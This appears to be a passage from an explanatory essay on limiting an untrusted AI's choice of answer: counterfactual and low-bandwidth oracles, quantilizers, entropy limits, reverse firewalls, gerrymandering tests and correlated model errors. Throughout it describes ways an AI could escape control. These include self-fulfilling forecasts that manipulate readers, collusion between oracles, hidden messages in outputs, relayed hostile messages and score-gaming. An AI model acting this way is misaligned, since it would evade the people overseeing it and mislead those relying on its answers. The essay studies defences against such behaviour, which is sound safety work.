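If an oracle gives a bank a 10 percent chance of failing, the depositors stay calm and the forecast is correct. A forecast of 95 percent would also be correct, because it would frighten them into withdrawing their money. Checking the oracle's record wouldn't reveal a preference for bank runs, because 95 percent of the banks it gave a 95 percent chance of failing would fail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even an AI that only makes predictions may in effect be free to choose among such self-fulfilling prophecies.

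Rewarding accuracy can make this worse. A common way to score a forecast o is by its squared error, (F − o)², where F is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The average squared error is 0.09 for the 10 percent forecast and about 0.05 for the 95 percent forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. An AI trained only to be accurate would therefore do better by causing the run.

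Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smoother version of the example. If the newspaper announces probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run makes that the actual chance, but none of these forecasts gets the best score. The forecaster gets the lowest average squared error by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual chance 94.6 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that remains correct after people hear it. For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that remains correct, but the forecaster may still score better with one self-fulfilling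 forecast than with another.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle avoids this by separating the answers that people use from the answers that earn a reward. One episode works like this:

1. The newspaper asks its question, and the oracle gives its answer to a sealed system.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, say with a probability of 1 in 100.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
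4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits to see whether the bank fails, scores the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest average score by reporting what it really expects. One such rule is 1 − (F − o)².

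If nobody reads a forecast, suppose the depositors stay calm and the bank fails 10 percent of the time. The two forecasts then earn:

| Forecast | Average score if people read it | Average score if nobody reads it | Counterfactual oracle's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.0019 |

An oracle scored on the answers people read would forecast 95 percent, while the counterfactual oracle does best by forecasting 10 percent. Changing how often answers are hidden multiplies both rewards by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which forecast is best. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causes and effects, in which nothing that happens after people read an answer affects the reward.

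The oracle also gains nothing from an answer that would persuade people to release it, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the answer.

This argument assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward in the current episode. An oracle that also cared about future episodes might accept no reward now to escape and earn more later. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong defends the assumption by saying that people give the oracle its goal, so they can define it one episode at a time.

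The argument also assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automated scoring. The oracle's operators must not ask a second oracle the same question after the device hides an answer, because they might act on the second answer and change the outcome used to score the first. They must also make sure that the scoring system can measure the outcome. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, somebody must try the treatment whenever the device hides the answer.

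Under these conditions, the oracle can give answers of any length. It may still have some choice over what it writes, since two versions of a long answer could earn the same score. If one version is harmful, the reward gives the oracle no reason to choose or avoid it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The only forecast for this company that would come true once published is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but not when they were public.

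This test shows what the oracle learns to predict, but the network was far too simple to try to manipulate anyone. No tests or working versions of either design seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a fixed list that people wrote so that no single answer could lead to its release. The one-bit theorem prover that Bob called useless is an extreme case.

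People read every answer and then reward the oracle according to what happens. For example, they might ask which of five companies' shares will do best next week. If the oracle's choice ranks r-th among the five, the reward is (5 − r)/4, which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst.

The safety argument holds even if the oracle wants to escape, because no answer on the list would let it. This assumes that people can recognize dangerous answers when they write the list, and that the oracle doesn't plan across episodes. If it did, it could combine several harmless answers into a harmful message.

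Using several oracles can create the same danger. Suppose people consider any message of up to five bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they can't score the first half until they have both halves, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. It is safer to split the question into parts that people can check and reward one at a time.

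A low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers, can still make self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a newspaper publishes the oracle's forecast for a bank, and the oracle can answer only "the bank will probably fail" or "the bank will probably survive". Either answer would come true if published, so the oracle decides whether the bank fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle announces it.

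The short list limits the damage from a bad choice, in line with the 2^b × ε bound, but doesn't remove the oracle's reason to make one. In return, people can ask about things no automated system could score. For example, they could fund both the research project the oracle recommends and one picked at random, and reward the oracle if they later judge its project to be better.

### What would people ask?

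In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to ask either kind of oracle. The entries are in the comments on *Contest*, and *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* lists the winners.

Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle. One of his ideas was to ask it for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum during some future period. If the device hid the answer, researchers would write their posts as usual, and software would compare them with the prediction. Otherwise, researchers could read the predicted posts instead of spending months writing them. Armstrong thought this oracle was best used to predict what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves.

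Two ideas shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. William_S proposed listing possible problems with a plan for building a safe AI and asking the oracle which one to think about. People would spend equal time on the problem it chose and on a randomly chosen one, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. Wei Dai suggested asking where to look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress.

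Wei Dai also suggested asking an oracle for the location and type of the most serious bug in a program. Experts would check that spot and reward the oracle according to how serious the bug was. This suits an untrusted AI well because people can confirm the bug themselves, although the oracle could still steer them away from a worse one.

Some of these lists are long. For a 100,000-line program and four types of bug, there are 400,000 possible answers, or nearly 19 bits. If the crime question allowed any square meter of the Earth's surface as an answer, the choice would take about 49 bits, and a false answer could send the police to an innocent person's home.

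### Will training produce the intended goal?

Armstrong and O'Rourke start with an oracle that maximizes a given reward. But developers train modern AI systems instead of giving them a goal directly, so a system may end up with a goal other than maximizing that reward.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in machine learning terms. Developers let the system answer first, then pick a few answers at random to train on and keep those hidden. The post quotes Paul Christiano's argument that if the system can't predict which answers the developers will pick, its answers in training can't differ noticeably from the ones people use, so good behavior in training should carry over.

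That argument is strong for average behavior but weak for rare disasters. Suppose a system with some other goal gives a manipulative answer to one question in a thousand. If developers hide 1 percent of answers, people have a 99 percent chance of reading the first manipulative one before training can penalize it.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes discuss a system trained only on past events, which its predictions couldn't have affected. A system that ignores its own influence and one that would exploit it make the same predictions about such events, so training can't distinguish between them. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce a system that cares only about its current prediction, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

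Commenters on the machine-learning post disagreed about how likely training is to produce a system that sacrifices accuracy now for the sake of later episodes. One argued that ordinary training would discourage this. Another replied that a system that cares about later episodes might be simpler, and so easier for training to find. Users of a counterfactual oracle therefore have to trust the training that gave it its goal, instead of having to trust its answers directly.

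### Answers about a world where nobody read them

The counterfactual oracle describes what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but people who read the answer are no longer in that situation. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that such an answer "describes the wrong world".

Suppose rumors have already made the bank 40 percent likely to fail. The oracle answers 40 percent, the depositors see a figure below 50 and calm down, and the real probability drops to 10 percent, so the answer is wrong but harmless. If the rumors had made failure 60 percent likely, the oracle would have answered 60 percent, and publishing that figure would have set off a panic. The oracle would then have caused a bank run even though it had no reason to cause one.

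For many questions, the difference doesn't matter. A weather forecast, for example, doesn't affect the weather. For warnings, the counterfactual answer may be what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that help them prevent what is predicted. An engineer who asks whether a bridge will collapse wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer.

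The newspaper can also protect itself by deciding in advance not to print certain forecasts. But then it needs to know how depositors will react, which the counterfactual oracle doesn't predict.

### When there is more than one oracle

Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't stop another oracle's answer from influencing readers. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, each oracle's answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being hidden, and depositors panic if either paper prints a forecast that puts the chance of a bank run above 50 percent. If the first oracle's answer is hidden but the second newspaper prints a forecast of 94 percent, the depositors still panic. The first oracle's best answer is therefore also about 94 percent. The same is true of the second oracle, so both newspapers predict a run and their forecasts cause it.

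Rubi and Johannes illustrate the same problem with two AI companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. One remedy is for the companies to share a random device that hides either both answers or neither. In the bank example, sharing the device makes 10 percent the best forecast again, but every company with a capable oracle has to cooperate.

A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested having each oracle assume that all its future answers would also be hidden. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a very unusual world. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being hidden, three in a row would be hidden only once in a million times, and the people asking would probably be frustrated and behave oddly. He preferred to hide answers less often and forbid people from asking again.

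### Messages from an AI that doesn't exist yet

One contest entry shows how an honest oracle could pass on a hostile message. The oracle's task is to predict a message that the user promises to write a week later if the device hides the oracle's answer. That message would contain whatever would have been most useful to know.

If a hostile AI would take over during a week in which the answer stayed hidden, it could write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would deliver that message to people in the present. The user might also include a later oracle's answer in the message, and that answer could include a still later one. A chain of one-week predictions could carry back a message from an AI built decades from now. The commenter who noticed this, cousin_it, won $150.

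The hostile AI would help itself only in a world where people read the answer, and it isn't in that world, so it might not try. The contest's participants also found a way to break the chain, which is for people to stop using oracles for N days whenever the device hides an answer about the next N days. This doesn't stop a hostile AI that appears within those N days.

Like Christiano's genies, oracles might cooperate without communicating. A commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that takes its own answer as evidence that earlier oracles gave a similar one. If that answer is designed to free oracles, an earlier oracle may already be free and about to release this one, so the oracle could consider the answer worth giving even though it can't change the past. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce oracles that consider only the direct effects of their answers, but here too,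 oracles that also consider what their answers are evidence of could behave identically in training.

### The cost of hiding answers

If a device hides 1 percent of answers, 10,000 questions produce only 100 scored answers to learn from. An answer about events ten years away can't be scored until then. Hiding more answers speeds up learning, but people may urgently need the hidden answers and be tempted to ask again, which the design forbids.

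Developers can hide fewer answers if they first train the system on historical data and use hidden answers mainly to keep it up to date. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only inside the oracle's model of the world. People can then read every answer, but because none is actually hidden, developers can't observe whether the model is right about what happens when one is.

### Taking the choice of forecast away from the AI

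More recent proposals let people use predictions of what would happen if they read the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats publishing a forecast as an action and predicts its effects. The newspaper could learn that printing 10 percent leads to a 10 percent risk of failure and printing 95 percent leads to a 95 percent risk. A separate program would then choose between the two forecasts using rules that people wrote and could inspect, such as preferring the safer outcome.

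Developers would never train this predictor on the effects of its own answers, so training would not directly favor one that steers events. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the share of dangerous ones among predictors with similar training scores, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. This is the same kind of bound as 2^b × ε. They argue that both numbers should be small but don't measure either, and they leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

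*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) keeps the reward for accuracy but makes two predictors compete. Suppose one treatment works half the time and another works a quarter of the time. A single predictor can score better by making the first treatment sound worse than it is, so that people choose the second, whose results are easier to predict. If each predictor's reward is its own score minus the other's, steering people to the more predictable treatment raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains. In simulations with eight possible actions, models trained this way gave more accurate predictions overall and led to better decisions. Hudson's main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities.

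Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead of picking one forecast. A fixed rule determines the range, which must include the outcome if the oracle says nothing and the outcome if people act on any part of the range. When rumors give the bank a 40 percent chance of failing, the simplest version of the rule gives "10 to 40 percent". The risk stays at 40 percent if the oracle says nothing, and it falls to 10 percent if depositors act on any figure in the range, because any of those figures calms them.

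The result depends heavily on which rule people adopt. In Heitzig's example of a startup company, announcing a 10, 80 or 90 percent chance of success makes that the actual chance. One rule gives a range of mostly 10 to 26 percent, with a few isolated values up to 40. Another, which must include every self-fulfilling forecast, gives 10 to 90 percent, which would tell the founder very little.

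## Can random selection or a second party take the choice away?

Many questions, such as how a hospital should schedule its operations, have a huge number of valid answers that differ in ways people care about. A rule that singles out one answer may single out a bad one, and the generator may be unable to prove that it followed the rule. The hospital could instead take the decision away from the generator and make it at random, or leave it to a trusted program or another AI.

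If a valid answer is picked completely at random, the risk of harm falls to ε. For the railway's 101 stations, a trusted program can do this without an AI by picking a night for the first station and tossing a coin for each later one. But a random schedule is usually mediocre, and people ask an AI because they want a good one.

### Picking at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*. It takes the answers a trusted source might produce, keeps the best few percent, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests the source could be a record of what people are likely to do.

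Suppose the hospital has an old, simple program that produces random valid schedules. One in 10,000 of these schedules would do serious harm that the check doesn't cover. The hospital generates 1,000 schedules, keeps the ten that end the day earliest, and rolls a ten-sided die to pick one. The fraction it keeps, q, is 0.01.

Let D(y) be the probability that the trusted source produces answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the quantilizer returns it. The quantilizer drops everything outside the best fraction q and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

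Q(y) ≤ D(y)/q.

If c(y) is the harm that answer y does, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all answers gives

Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(y)c(y).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. The hospital's risk is at most 1 in 100, and it reaches that level only if every harmful schedule is among the earliest to finish. If the hospital instead searched for the single schedule that finishes earliest, and that schedule was harmful, the hospital would get it every time the search succeeded.

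A smaller q gives better schedules but raises the limit on risk. If finishing times follow a bell curve, the hospital can expect:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average earliness, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (purely random) | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% |

Each row multiplies the possible risk by ten, while the gain in earliness shrinks.

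The proof doesn't depend on how anyone ranks the answers. An untrusted AI could therefore choose the ten schedules for the shortlist, as long as the trusted program produced the 1,000 candidates and a fair die determines the final pick. This gives the AI about as much influence as 6.6 bits of choice (log₂ 100).

### Where do the candidates come from?

If the AI also wrote the candidates, all 1,000 could be harmful, and choosing one by die roll would not help. A quantilizer therefore needs a source of answers that people already trust and that sometimes produces good ones. The hospital's old program may be such a source, but no trusted source was likely to prove the Riemann hypothesis even once in a trillion attempts.

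*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers drawing answers from an AI model that imitates people. If the model writes only one answer, the system is no more powerful than a random capable person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Sampling many answers and returning the best makes both more likely.

The guarantee also depends on the qualities of an answer that the ranking doesn't measure. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that quantilizers offer the best possible guarantee when those qualities can be extremely bad but only moderately good. If they can also be extremely good, a few excellent answers can offset disastrous ones in the source's average, so a good average is little evidence of safety. In that case, only copying the source exactly is sure to do as well as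 the source.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. But the hopping task was the only one where a quantilizer clearly beat a system that simply imitated the demonstrations. Quantilizers did slightly worse than the imitator on the other two, including the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and a trained model only approximates one.

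MIRI also notes that quantilizers can do badly when they make repeated decisions. If a plan takes ten steps and the quantilizer picks each from the best tenth, a particular harmful plan can become 10^10 times as likely. According to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

### Staying close to the average of correct behavior

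Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad and used to direct a research program at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, suggests entropy regularization for questions with too many different valid answers. This would limit the AI's choice without a separate source of candidates. The AI assigns a probability to each answer, and a stream of certified random numbers determines which one is chosen. The AI must keep its probabilities close to the average of all correct ways of behaving.

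A standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(y) × log₂(P(y)/C(y)),

where P(y) is the probability that the AI gives to answer y and C(y) is the average probability. Suppose C treats all valid colorings of the 101 countries equally. An AI that always returns the same coloring has a divergence of 101.6 bits. One that picks at random from half of the colorings has a divergence of 1 bit, and one that picks at random from all of them has a divergence of 0. If the divergence can never exceed b bits, the AI can't send more than b bits of information on average through its choice.

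The random numbers must come from outside the AI. Quanta Magazine reports a proof that machine-generated content can hide a message with perfect security, meaning that no detector can distinguish it from content with no hidden message. An AI that supplied its own random numbers could replace them with an encrypted message, and its answers would carry the message while still following exactly the right probabilities.

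Dalrymple hasn't worked out all the details. He hopes to use GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its score, and to derive a reliable estimate of the divergence. That will be hard when nobody knows all the correct behaviors. One estimate in the same online discussion is that about one bit per sentence might still leak, because reducing the leak further takes more and more computation. A thousand sentences would then leak about 1,000 bits, enough for 200 letters, so the method might rule out a leak of a gigabyte but not a short message.

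Limiting divergence also protects less against harmful selection than a quantilizer does. Suppose one valid answer in a million is harmful. A quantilizer that keeps the best half has a divergence of 1 bit and can at most double the risk, to two in a million. An AI restricted only to a divergence of 1 bit could return a harmful answer about 7 percent of the time and pick at random otherwise. Divergence is an average, so the AI can concentrate its deviation in a few answers, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each answer can become. A scheme meant to prevent both messages and sabotage would need both kinds of limit.

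### Rewriting the answer on its way out

Cryptographers can remove a sender's choice without knowing what the sender was trying to say. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) introduced the *reverse firewall*, a separate machine that rewrites outgoing messages. It protects people from their own computer, in case someone has tampered with it, rather than protecting the computer from the outside world as an ordinary firewall does.

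ElGamal encryption, a relative of the signature scheme with subliminal channels, shows how this works. The receiver has a secret number a and a public key z = gᵃ mod p. To encrypt a message M, the sender picks a random number t and sends

(gᵗ, M × zᵗ) mod p.

A corrupted sender could choose t so that the first number contains a few bits of a secret. The firewall therefore picks its own random number u, multiplies the first number by gᵘ and the second by zᵘ, and passes on

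(gᵗ⁺ᵘ, M × zᵗ⁺ᵘ) mod p.

The receiver decrypts this to the same M. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the sender's choice of t, because u has randomized it. The firewall needs only the public key, so it never learns M or a. But it must pick u at random, since a firewall that cooperated with the sender could restore the hidden message.

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also showed how to convert any protocol into one that reverse firewalls can protect in this way. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls for Interactive Proof Systems* (Ganesh, Magri and Venturi, 2020) applies reverse firewalls to some proofs in which a prover and verifier exchange messages. Chakraborty, Magri and colleagues extend reverse firewalls to protocols that run alongside others, and *Guarding the Signal* (2025) applies them to secure messaging.

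The method works well here because anyone can turn a valid ciphertext into another, randomly chosen one with the same meaning. Few of the answers people want from an AI can be randomized this way.

For a mathematical proof, a trusted program can shuffle the order of independent lemmas and replace their names, much as a normal form would, but it can't replace the argument with a different one chosen at random. If the asker only needs to convince other people that a proof exists, publishing a zero-knowledge proof is a stronger option. It convinces a verifier that somebody holds a valid proof while revealing almost nothing about which one.

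Changing a program's output is often easier than changing its code. The company whose program favored one supplier could add a few trusted lines of code that shuffle bills due on the same day. The supplier would then lose its advantage, even if nobody had noticed the favoritism. The hospital could randomly swap operations of equal length, provided doctors agree which patients can safely trade places. Neither fix would stop the program from copying data to another computer.

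A physical design leaves less room for rewriting, but engineers can still remove unnecessary precision. Suppose a design lists 1,000 dimensions to the nearest thousandth of a millimeter, but only tenths matter. The last two digits of each dimension can carry about 6.6 bits, or about 6,600 bits for the whole design. Engineers can round each dimension to the nearest tenth and run the check again. They can't randomize the shape of a bridge in the same way, because its shape determines how it carries a load.

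### Comparing one map with many others

When nobody can rewrite an answer, people can still ask whether choosing it was suspicious. US courts have considered this question about electoral maps. Many maps satisfy legal rules such as equal populations and connected districts, so the politicians who draw a map can pick one that favors their party. This practice, called gerrymandering, is a clear example of harmful selection.

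Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, give a test for it:

1. Start with the proposed map.
2. Make a small random change, such as moving one neighborhood into the next district, and keep the change if the new map is still legal.
3. Repeat this many times, measuring how much each map favors one party.
4. Find the fraction of maps, ε, that are at least as biased as the original, counting the original itself. (This ε is not the fraction of harmful answers.)

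If the original map had been a random choice among the legal ones, the probability of a result this extreme would be at most

√(2ε).

For example, if the original is the most biased of 10,000 maps, the probability is at most √(2/10,000), or about 1.4 percent. With 10,000 independent random maps it would be 0.01 percent, but each map on the walk resembles the one before. Nobody knows how long a walk must be before its maps are as varied as a random sample, but the theorem holds for a walk of any length.

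The square root appears because the first map on a walk only has to be more biased than the maps after it, while a map in the middle has to be more biased than those on both sides. Let p be the probability that a random legal map is the most biased on a walk of n maps that starts from it. The changes are reversible, so a map in the middle can be treated as the start of two separate walks, one forward and one backward. Neither is longer than the full walk, so the map is the most biased on both with probability at least p². This holds at each of the n positions. Only one map can be the most biased, so these n probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore p² is at most 1/n, and p is at most 1/√n. The factor of 2 covers maps that are extreme without being the most extreme.

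Pegden used this approach as an expert witness in a lawsuit over Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map. He made about a trillion random changes to the map, and 99.999999 percent of the resulting maps had less partisan bias than the original. That makes ε about one in 100 million, so by the formula a random legal map would give a result this extreme at most about once in 7,000 times. Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down the map in January 2018.

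The result is strong evidence that whoever drew the map took account of party or of something closely linked to it. It doesn't identify the motive. Mapmakers don't claim to choose at random, and a legitimate aim that the test leaves out, such as keeping a city in one district, could also make a map unusual. A small p-value also doesn't show by itself how extreme a map is. *Separating Effect from Significance in Markov Chain Tests* (Chikina, Frieze and colleagues, 2019) therefore develops versions of the test that can show a map to be "extremely unusual (rather than just atypical)" in how fragile its bias is. If almost any small change makes a map fairer, somebody probably tuned it carefully.

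The railway could use a similar test on its repair plan, and the plan that closes 51 stations in one night would stand out immediately. The test is harder to apply to an AI's answers in general. If people ask an AI for an excellent schedule, it should return an outlier, so the test must measure something they didn't ask it to improve. Drift can also produce outliers, as with the fragile schedules that finish early. And if a generator has information about which quality people will measure, it can return an answer that looks ordinary by that measure but does harm in some other way.

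### Would a second AI help?

People could also give the same question to several AI systems. This would be particularly useful for canonical answers, where a generator can lie by claiming that no earlier valid answer exists. A second generator can expose the lie by producing an earlier valid answer. The asker needs only one system that is honest and able to find the answer, and doesn't have to know which one it is.

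However, a second system helps much only if the two rarely fail together. Suppose each system misses or withholds the earliest answer 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both do so only 1 percent of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.77, both fail about 8 percent of the time, which is little better than using one system.

That correlation is realistic for at least one task, forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally good forecasts with independent errors would cut the variance of the error by 67 percent. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three cuts it by only 15 percent, and averaging more models with the same correlation could not cut it by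 more than 23 percent.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. Using several models can therefore help a lot when a verifier can recognize a right answer, but it helps much less with leftover choice, where people would need the models' votes to judge something the verifier doesn't check.

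Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a question may have one especially tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often other models do so on the same questions. As its title indicates, signs of how differently two models produce their answers help predict how often they fail together. An asker could use such signs to choose a second system.

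Choosing a second model from a different company doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors tended to be. If that trend continues, independent systems will become harder to find as AI improves.

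These studies measured honest mistakes, so they don't show whether two systems would make the same harmful choice on purpose. That could be less likely if their goals differ, or more likely if they come from the same model and each can predict what the other will do. People also can't treat every mismatch as a warning, as they can in diverse double-compiling, because two honest AI systems will usually return different schedules. If the systems agree, that may only mean that they learned from the same data.
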